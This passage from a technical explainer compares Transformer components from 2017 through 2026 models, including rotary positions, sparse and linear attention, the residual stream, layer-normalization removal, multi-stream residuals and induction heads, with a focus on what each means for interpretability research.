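Like the 2017 model, GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector. It learns these position vectors in training and has only 1,024 of them, so it has none for later positions. Rotary position encoding leaves the token's vector unchanged. Inside each attention head, it rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position.

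Take one pair, with a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$. Before rotation they point at angles $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$. If the pair turns by $\omega$ per position, its contribution to the score is

$$|q||k|\cos\big((\theta_q + m\omega) - (\theta_k + n\omega)\big) = |q||k|\cos\big(\theta_q - \theta_k + (m-n)\omega\big)$$

The score depends on position only through the distance $m-n$. If the query and key are both (1, 0) and $\omega$ is 0.5 radians, positions 5 and 3 give a score of 0.54, and so do positions 105 and 103. Rotation builds relative position into every score without adding weights, whereas the 2017 model had to learn to extract it.

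The rotation normally affects only queries and keys, so the values carry no position. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same vectors as keys and values, so rotating the keys also adds position to the values. It rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each vector, and afterwards rotates the same part of each head's output backwards by the query's position. A token's contribution to the output then depends on its distance from the query.

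Rotary positions still work poorly on texts much longer than those used in training, and some recent models drop them. Merrill and colleagues removed them late in the training of Olmo Hybrid, a variant of Olmo 3 in which most attention layers are linear. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the model scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while a version that kept rotary positions with a standard adjustment for length scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, they scored 92.2 and 92.8 respectively. The proposed explanation is that linear layers already register word order because they process tokens in sequence.

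### Sparse and linear attention

Shared keys make the cache smaller, but the model still has to compare each new token with every earlier one. For a text of a million tokens, this is about 500 billion scores per head in each layer.

Sparse attention reads only part of the text. After its first two layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first kind stores one entry for every four tokens, a weighted average with learned weights. A small scoring network picks the 1,024 entries that look most relevant to the current token, and the heads read only those. A million-token text has 250,000 such entries. The second kind stores one entry for every 128 tokens and reads all of them, about 7,800 for the same text. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most.

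DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, the model needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a cache 10% as large. But an attention weight in these layers often applies to a whole block of tokens, so a picture of the weights can't show which word in the block mattered.

Linear attention removes the softmax. The output at position $t$ is then a plain weighted sum, and the terms can be regrouped:

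$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^T\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a running total. The layer adds $v_t k_t^T$ to it and can then discard the key and value, so the layer's memory stays the same size however long the text is. This brings back the recurrence that the Transformer removed, but in a linear form that still allows parallel training.

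A plain running total has difficulty replacing old information. If the layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and later 5 under the same key, reading that key gives 8. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, instead adds the difference between the new value and what the key currently returns. In this example, a full-strength update adds 5 − 3 = 2, so the key returns 5. A gate can also fade old contents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that rotary positions don't apply here because the layer has no table of query–key scores. A small convolution over four neighbouring tokens supplies local word order.

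A fixed-size memory can't hold everything, and Merrill and colleagues note that such layers struggle to copy or recall exact passages. Most recent designs therefore mix the two types. Qwen3.5 and Olmo Hybrid keep full attention in a quarter of their layers. The model card of *Kimi K3*, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, lists 69 linear layers and 24 with latent attention. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model has no position encoding, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with sparse attention.

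The change matters for interpretability because the linear layers have no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) points out for Qwen3.5. About three quarters of the layers in these models therefore can't be visualized with the kind of attention picture that Vaswani and colleagues published.

### The components side by side

The table compares the 2017 base model with the smallest GPT-2, a common baseline for interpretability work, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public. The largest GPT-2 had the same design as the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights.

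| Component | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 12, decoder-only | 61, decoder-only |
| Weights | 65 million | 124 million | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active per token |
| Numbers per vector | 512 | 768 | 7,168 |
| Vocabulary | About 37,000 | 50,257 | About 128,000 |
| Longest text | Trained on sentence pairs | 1,024 tokens | 1 million tokens |
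| Positions | Sinusoids added to the input | Learned vectors added to the input | Rotary, on 64 of 512 numbers |
| Heads per attention step | 8 | 12 | 128 |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Separate for each head | One vector for all heads, both key and value |
| What a position can read | Whole source, earlier output | All earlier tokens | Compressed blocks and the last 128 tokens |
| Feed-forward layer | 2,048 neurons, ReLU | 3,072 neurons, a smooth variant of ReLU | Mixture of 385 gated networks, 7 active per token |
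| Layer normalization | After each addition | Before each sub-layer | Before each sub-layer, simplified |
| Residual connections | One vector per position | One vector per position | Four vectors per position, mixed by learned weights |
| Training target | Next token of the translation | Next token | Next token and the one after it |

The table can't include a column for the leading closed models because their developers publish little about architecture. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. Outsiders largely have to guess how closely the closed models resemble the open ones.

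### What a fair comparison holds equal

A matched comparison changes one component and holds as much else equal as possible. Experimenters can't hold everything equal, because a new component usually changes the number of weights, the speed and the final loss together. What they choose to hold equal can determine which design looks better.

Merrill and colleagues made a careful comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, which replaces three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers need more weights, so the team cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and made each one smaller. The two models ended up with 7.0 and 6.8 billion weights and similar training speeds, and they trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.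 The saving therefore depends on the measure, even within one pair of training runs. At the end of this stage of training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code. Later stages are less closely matched because the hybrid then had a different batch size and slightly different data.

A model's "number of weights" can mean the number it stores, the number it uses for each token, or the number that are nonzero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for any one token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, and in the sparsest only about one in a thousand is nonzero. The experiments widen the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. This is a reasonable way to test what a fixed number of connections can do, but the nonzero count indicates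 little about the compute required, because ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros too.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the measures can diverge. The baseline has 100 million weights and reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10 billion tokens. A sparse redesign has 1 billion weights, of which 50 million are nonzero, and needs 20 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token.

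| Measure (hypothetical) | Baseline | Redesign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 100 million | 50 million | 0.5 |
| Stored weights | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 |
| Training tokens to reach a loss of 3.0 | 10 billion | 20 billion | 2 |
| Operations, nonzero weights only | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Operations, including zeros | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 20 |

Depending on the measure, the redesign could be described as half the size of the baseline, equal to it in computation, or twenty times as resource-intensive. Special hardware that skipped the zeros would bring actual resource use closer to the figure in the fourth row, but training might still use more. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues calculate a training signal for every weight, including those at zero, because the set of nonzero weights can change at each step. They call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy".

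To test whether a redesign is easier to understand, it is often best to compare it with an ordinary model that has the same loss. A model that predicts badly may be simple inside because it has learned little. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore compare the circuits of sparse and ordinary models with similar loss. This comparison does not measure the resources each model needs to reach that loss.

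Models trained with equal computation are a suitable baseline for measuring how much performance a model loses when it is made interpretable. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, made this comparison at several levels of computation, training models with and without its concept module, a layer of named concepts before the output. The company also compares its finished 8-billion-weight model with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and reports an average score within about 10% of theirs. The second comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept module, because the models also differ in training data and other parts of their design.

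### Small baselines

Many interpretability redesigns are still compared only with small GPT-2-style models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, for instance, use a GPT-2-style decoder trained on Python code and examine it on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. A small baseline takes little compute to train many times, and researchers already know it well.

But results at this size may not carry over to larger models. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), a study of efficiency rather than interpretability, compared linear with ordinary attention. Linear attention lowered perplexity by 2.79 at a width of 128 numbers, by 2.55 at 256 and by 1.12 at 512, but raised it by 0.10 at 1,024. In another test, linear attention's perplexity was 1.11 lower, but its layers also had more weights. When ordinary attention had the same number of weights, the difference fell to 0.85, about three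 times the typical variation between training runs with different random starts. An experiment at a single small width, without matching the number of weights, would have overstated the advantage. The performance lost by using an interpretable component could also grow or shrink with model size.

GPT-2-style baselines also lack most of the components in the last column of the table. A method that gives each attention head a readable role requires each head to have its own keys and values, and a method that reads attention weights requires every layer to have attention weights. Neither condition holds throughout Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3. A redesign that matches a GPT-2-style model might also fall behind a current one, because the baseline lacks later improvements. To test this, researchers would have to add the redesign to a current architecture and train the modified model alongside an unaltered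 copy, as Merrill and colleagues did for linear attention.

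## The residual stream and layer normalization

Most attempts to analyse or redesign a Transformer start from its residual connections. Each sub-layer adds its output to its input, so the vector at each position accumulates changes as it passes through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and uses it to divide a model's prediction into contributions from individual parts. The division is exact only without layer normalization, so some researchers have removed normalization from trained models. Others have split the residual stream.

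### The stream as a sum

Each part of a layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Once written, information stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it. In a decoder-only model, the final vector at a position is therefore

$$r = x_0 + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + f_l\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding (including any position vector), $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds, and $f_l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms.

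The 2017 Transformer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by $W^O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of $W^O$ and adding the results, so each head has its own term in the sum.

A token's logit is the dot product of $r$ with that token's output weights, so it is the sum of separate contributions from each term in $r$. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. Suppose a tiny model with two numbers per vector has read "She walked along the river", and the output weights for "bank" are (1, 1).

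| Part | Vector it adds | Contribution to the logit of "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Attention head | (4, −2) | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Feed-forward layer | (2, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 7 + 1 = 8 |

These are only direct effects. The head may also have changed what the feed-forward layer computed, and the table includes that influence under the feed-forward layer.

To trace indirect effects, Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers into a sum of terms, each following one path from an input token to the logits. With the attention weights held fixed, a model with two attention layers of 12 heads each and no feed-forward layers has 169 paths: one that skips both layers, 24 through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer. The path that skips both layers depends only on the current token, so it helps predict common pairs such as "Barack" followed by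 "Obama". For a path through a head, they analyse which tokens the head attends to separately from what it writes to the residual stream.

The same multiplication can connect any two layers. Multiplying the matrix one layer writes with by the matrix a later layer reads with gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which measure how much of the first layer's output the later layer takes in. But their detailed analysis covers only models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and they call their lack of progress on feed-forward layers a major weakness. They also leave out layer normalization.

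### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

The rotation argument for word vectors applies to the whole stream, because every part reads and writes through a weight matrix that can absorb the rotation. So the individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it measures effects on the logits of specific tokens, and rotation does not change those effects.

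A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues expect this bottleneck to hold information in superposition and to be unusually hard to interpret. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative.

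### Normalizing before or after each part

The clean sum doesn't describe the 2017 model, which normalizes the stream after every addition. Most later decoder-only models normalize only the copy that each sub-layer reads. With $F_l$ for the computation of sub-layer $l$, the two versions are

$$\text{2017:}\quad x_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{later:}\quad x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)\big)$$

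In the 2017 encoder, the embedding goes through 12 normalizations before the end of the stack. Each divides it by a number that depends on everything else in the stream at that position. In the later version, nothing rescales the stream between layers, and it is normalized only once, just before the output layer. The rotation argument also fits the later version better, because layer normalization has a separate weight for each coordinate. In the 2017 version these weights act on the stream itself, so a rotation would change their effect.

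Developers made the change to improve training. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) notes that normalizing first reduces training instability but doesn't fully solve the problems of very deep models. *FLUID* (2026) describes a trade-off. Normalizing first keeps the training signal stable but makes the vectors of neighbouring layers very similar, so extra layers contribute less. Normalizing afterwards makes the layers more varied, but the training signal is more likely to fade as it passes back through them.

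### How normalization breaks the attribution

Current language models use either layer normalization, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, or a simpler form called RMSNorm, for root mean square. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and has no added vector $b$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = a \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2}$$

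Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in $x$, and $a$ again holds trained weights. Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that software can merge $a$, $b$ and the subtraction of the mean into neighbouring weight matrices. The two forms are then equivalent, and only the division remains, because its divisor differs between tokens and so can't be merged.

In the example, the final vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. With $a$ set to 1, the logit of "bank" falls from 8 to 8/5 = 1.6. If we divide each contribution by the same 5, the attention head seems to add 2/5 = 0.4.

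We can check this by removing the head, which leaves the vector (3, 3). Its root mean square is 3, so the logit is 6/3 = 2. Removing the head raises the logit by 0.4, so the head's true direct effect is −0.4. The head wrote something that favours "bank", but it also lengthened the vector, and the larger divisor shrank the other two contributions by more than the head added. Real models have many more terms, so one head rarely changes the divisor this much, but the error arises in the same way.

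The division also occurs before every sub-layer, so a part that writes a long vector weakens the other parts' contributions to what nearly all later parts read. This makes it hard to isolate a circuit. When an experimenter removes most parts, the normalization scales up what is left, which can make the remaining circuit look more effective than it is. Researchers usually record the divisors from one run and treat them as constants.

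### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim instead removed the division by $\sigma$ from the smallest GPT-2. Earlier work had found that $\sigma$ varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. This suggested that a constant could replace it. Replacing $\sigma$ in all layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, so he replaced it in one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each step so the other weights could adjust.

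He started with the normalizations before the feed-forward layers. He then treated the inputs to queries and keys separately from the inputs to values, which were more sensitive. He finished with the normalization before the output layer. At first he used a second constant for the first position and the end-of-text markers, but he later removed these exceptions. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one processor.

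The best model without normalization had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that kept normalization and had the same extra training. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text from four options, accuracy was 29.5% without normalization and 30.0% with it. This comparison is not very informative, because guessing would give 25%.

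Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights. They recomputed the average $\sigma$ on each batch and fixed its value when they removed the normalization. They also added a loss penalty for differences in $\sigma$ between positions, because an earlier version without it had worked only for the smallest model. The table gives losses on a filtered version of the Pile.

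| GPT-2 size | Extra training steps | Original | Extra training, normalization kept | Extra training, normalization removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

The increase in loss from removing normalization doesn't grow with model size in this range. Longer training didn't close the gap, which suggests that normalization gives a small lasting benefit. The results also depend on the filter, which excludes texts with tokens that never occur in the training data. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Their median losses were close, so the high average is due to a very small number of texts on which the model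 makes confident but wrong predictions. Normalization may therefore protect a model against unfamiliar input, which an average over ordinary text wouldn't reveal.

### Which methods improved

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final vector. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average effect. In the model without normalization, the error was necessarily zero because the final vector maps linearly to the logits. The 49% figure is more informative because it measures the error from treating the normalization divisor as fixed, which is the usual approximation.

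Removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt, replaces an activation with its value from a slightly different prompt, and measures how the output changes. It estimates this change from the slope of the output, which avoids a separate run for each activation. On 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to work out which of two people receives an object, the errors were about as large without normalization as with it. Many researchers had blamed normalization for these errors, but Baroni and colleagues conclude that other non-linear steps probably cause them.

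Removing normalization also stopped certain neurons from lowering the model's confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last feed-forward layer add nearly the same amount to every logit. This has almost no direct effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the neurons also lengthen the vector, so normalization divides it by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with their averages, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the model without normalization didn't change. That model was also overconfident, with an average uncertainty (entropy) of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original.

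The two models also differ at the first token. Its vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalization, nearly ten times that of other tokens, but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. A circuit found in the altered model may therefore be missing or different in the original. Heimersheim acknowledges that nobody knows how well findings would transfer, and he doesn't expect developers to remove normalization from commercial models. He offers the altered GPT-2 as a simpler model to study in its own right. Nobody had applied the method to newer families of models either, so its effect on the performance of current architectures remains unknown.

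### Two streams with separate roles

Even without normalization, every part writes to the same stream, so a later reader can't tell from the vector alone which part wrote what. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divide the stream into a token stream $x_t$ and a context stream $x_e$. The token stream starts as the token embedding and the context stream starts at zero. In each layer,

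$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(x_t + x_e,\ x_t), \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{FFN}(x_t + x_e)$$

The feed-forward layer reads both streams but writes only to the context stream. Attention computes its queries and keys from both streams, but takes its values only from the token stream and writes only to it. So what a feed-forward layer computes at "river" can influence where other positions attend, but attention can't carry it to those positions. This makes the design much more restrictive than an ordinary Transformer.

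In a stricter version, the token stream never changes and attention writes to the context stream. Each attention weight then always applies to the original token at a position, whereas in an ordinary Transformer a head attending to a position may collect information that came from other tokens.

The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. Each head has its own slice of the stream, and Kerce and Fox compare several ways of mixing the slices:

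- Dense mixing uses an ordinary weight matrix, in which every number can affect every other.
- Independent mixing gives each head a matrix for its own slice, with no exchange between heads.
- Kronecker mixing combines whole slices, using one weight for each pair of heads.

If two heads hold (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the Kronecker weights for the first head are 1 and 0.5, its new slice is (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 4). With eight heads, an 8 × 8 table of weights describes all the exchange between them. Kronecker mixing can't rearrange the numbers within a slice, as independent mixing can, so it isn't strictly more expressive than independent mixing, although Kerce and Fox say it is.

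Normalization usually computes one divisor for the whole vector, so a large value in one head's slice would shrink all the other slices. The Dual-Stream Transformer normalizes each slice separately, so one head can't affect another through the divisor. The division still makes attribution within a slice inexact.

### What the split costs

The main experiments used models of roughly 23 to 29 million weights trained on school teaching materials.

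| Mixing in attention (values and output) | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Weights per 512 × 512 attention matrix | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 262,144 | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 64 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 32,768 | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 32,768 | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing in attention and describe its performance as near-baseline. Its increase in loss corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 6%, compared with about 22% for fully independent mixing. These increases look smaller when expressed as percentages of loss.

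The model in the first row also already has two streams, unlike an ordinary Transformer. In a separate experiment with a larger vocabulary and less training, going from one stream to two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, and the version with the unchanging token stream had a loss of 2.66. The split therefore raises the loss by about 3%, before any increase from restricted mixing.

*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper, gives a more direct comparison, using models trained on short children's stories. An ordinary Transformer reached a loss of 1.81, and a model with an unchanging token stream and independent attention heads reached 1.91, about 5% higher. But the ordinary model had 22.2 million weights and the redesign had 18.5 million, so some of the gap may be due to size. Making the feed-forward layers independent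 as well raised the loss to 2.10, in a model with 13.4 million weights.

The absolute losses in the first paper are hard to reconcile. The version with an unchanging token stream, Kronecker attention and an 8,000-token vocabulary has a loss of 2.66 in one experiment and 1.84 in another. That difference is far larger than any of the increases in loss the experiments were designed to measure.

### Whether the streams are easier to understand

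Kerce and Fox tested the division by removing one stream at a time from a trained model. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.89 without the token stream and to 3.12 without the context stream. They take this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. The larger increase shows that the model depends more on the token stream, which is unsurprising because attention gets all its values from that stream. The test doesn't show whether a person can tell what either stream contains.

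In another test, they multiplied the attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 normally give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but after multiplication by 16 the first position gets nearly all the weight. A model that relied on precise blends of several tokens should then fail. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing and by 27% with independent attention, which they read as evidence that the models select individual tokens in a nearly discrete way. However, the loss rose by only 20% with dense mixing, so the result is no evidence for a benefit from restricted mixing. All three models had the same unchanging token stream, so without an ordinary Transformer for comparison, the test can't show a benefit from the split either.

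They also looked for heads that connect pronouns with the nouns they refer to. In the first paper, the best head in a model with independent attention attended most to the right noun in 48.3% of cases, while heads in the dense model reached 25 to 30%. But in the companion paper, the best head of an ordinary Transformer reached 46.9%. The test contained only 29 pronouns, so the difference between 48.3% and 46.9% is less than one pronoun.

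The companion paper places more emphasis on where such heads are. The redesign's best heads were concentrated in two neighbouring layers, while the ordinary model's were more spread out. To illustrate this, Kerce and Fox compare the redesign's five best heads with the heads in the same positions in the ordinary model, which score between 5% and 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because there is no reason to expect a function to appear in the same place in two separately trained models.

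Kerce and Fox got better evidence by weakening the heads that most favoured recent words and measuring how much the model's preference for the right noun changed. It changed by 0.16 standard deviations in the redesign and 0.67 in the ordinary model. This suggests that the redesign separates word order from meaning somewhat better, though the preference is itself measured from attention weights, and the paper tests only very small models. Kerce and Fox also acknowledge that splitting the stream doesn't address superposition, so either stream may still be hard to read. Some other redesigns divide the stream further, into named variables.

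### Several streams for capability

Large developers have also begun to use several residual streams, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a paper from ByteDance, wanted to escape the trade-off between a fading training signal and overly similar layers. They report significantly better performance than with ordinary residual connections. Their method keeps $n$ streams as the rows of a matrix $X$ and updates them by

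$$X_{l+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\mathrm{post}}_l)^T F_l\big(H^{\mathrm{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

The $n$ weights in $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input for the sub-layer. The $n$ weights in $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ determine how much of the sub-layer's output each stream receives. The $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the old streams with one another. All three can change from token to token.

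The mixing can make training unstable. If each of 86 sub-layers enlarged the signal by 10%, the signal would end up about 3,600 times as large. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek, therefore introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which require $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. With two streams, for example, the matrix could have 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. It would then turn values of 10 and 2 into 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12.

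*DeepSeek-V4* uses this method with four streams, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes another language model that uses a modified version. In the original method, the weights in $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ can be as large as 2 and may amplify each sub-layer's output. *Motif 3* gradually lowers this limit to 1 during training. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) notes that extra streams need more memory and slow the model down.

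The main difficulty for interpretability is that a vector written in an early layer passes through every later mixing matrix before it reaches the output, so its direct effect depends on all those matrices, which vary with the token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most existing interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't directly transfer to models with several.

The streams also have no assigned roles. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that in the models studied, most of the signal and most interpretable features ended up in one dominant stream, with little mixing between streams. The streams in such a model behave much like a single stream.

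Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights and 43 layers. They measured how many of the four streams a sub-layer effectively uses. If it reads equally from all four, the count is 4, and if it reads 70% from one stream and 10% from each of the others, the count is 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Two of the streams dominated reading at most places in the first half of the model and the other two did in the second half, so no single stream dominated throughout.

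They then changed the mixing matrices without retraining the model. Turning off mixing in the last 21 layers raised perplexity by 1.9%, while turning it off in the first 22 raised it by 41%. Yet replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. This is encouraging for attribution because an analyst could treat the mixing as fixed with little loss of accuracy. The normalization and the weights for reading and writing would still vary with the token, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test attribution itself.

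*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams towards different objectives and studies how this changes the flow of information through the layers. This is closer to the Dual-Stream Transformer, which assigns each stream a role, but it keeps a form of residual connection that large models already use.

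## Attention

Attention heads are the only parts of an ordinary Transformer that move information between positions. Each head computes a table of weights that people can inspect. For years researchers used these tables to explain what a model had done, although the weights show only part of what a head does. Some redesigns therefore set most of the weights to exactly zero, and another replaces attention with a few dozen channels that people can try to name.

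### Where a head reads and what it moves

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from. Its values and output weights determine what it takes from them. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score for position $i$ reading from position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (x_iW^Q)(x_jW^K)^T = x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^T, \qquad W_{QK} = W^Q(W^K)^T$$

Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, and the head then adds this vector to the residual stream:

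$$a_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W^VW^O_h$$

Here $W^O_h$ is the head's block of the output matrix $W^O$. Elhage and colleagues analyse heads through these two products, which define the query–key circuit and the output–value circuit. In the 2017 base model, both are 512 × 512 matrices. Software doesn't compute them when it runs a model, because multiplying by two narrow matrices takes much less computation. But the products are more meaningful than the queries and keys. Doubling every weight in $W^Q$ and halving every weight in $W^K$ changes all the queries and keys but leaves $W_{QK}$ and the head's behaviour the same.

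In a model with a single attention layer, $x_i$ is a token's embedding (ignoring position). Combining the two products with the embedding and output matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table shows how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other shows how attending to a token changes every logit. For example, a head at the word "the" might attend to an earlier "river" and raise the logit of "bank". The word "river" alone determines which logits rise, while "the" affects only how much they rise.

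Newer forms of attention complicate this account. Rotary positions insert a rotation between $W^Q$ and $W^K$, so a head has a different query–key matrix for every distance between tokens. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same vectors as keys and values, so training can't adjust what a head reads from a token without also affecting which tokens it reads from.

### How two heads continue a pattern

Heads in successive layers can work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. After "A B … A", an induction head predicts B. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared once in the text, the model can then predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs", even if the name never occurred in its training data.

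A single attention layer can't do this. At the second A, the head has to attend to the position just after the first A, which holds B. But before any attention, the vector at that position represents only B and its place in the text, with nothing about the token before it. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

Suppose the text is a start marker followed by A B C A. Each vector has three numbers for the current token and three for the previous token, and the last three are zero at first. In 3 × 3 blocks, the two matrices that matter most are

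$$W_{OV}^{\text{layer 1}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{\text{layer 2}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves numbers unchanged. The head in layer 1 attends to the position before, using position information that the example leaves out. Its output–value matrix copies that position's current-token numbers into the previous-token numbers here. The query–key matrix in layer 2 then compares the current token at the reading position with the previous token at every other position, and gives a score of 4 for a match.

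| Position | Token | Current-token numbers | Previous-token numbers | Score from position 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start marker | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.017 |

The layer-2 head puts 93% of its attention weight on B. Its output–value matrix passes on the current-token numbers, which gives 0.034 for A, 0.932 for B and 0.017 for C. The output layer turns these into a higher logit for B.

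A plot of the layer-2 head's attention weights would show the head attending from the second A to B, but not that it does so because the layer-1 head had copied information about A to B's position.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights apply to positions, and the vector at a position can contain information from other words. This was central to a dispute that began in 2019, when researchers commonly highlighted the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly on recurrent networks rather than Transformers. Each recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles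 and hospital notes, and answering questions about a text.

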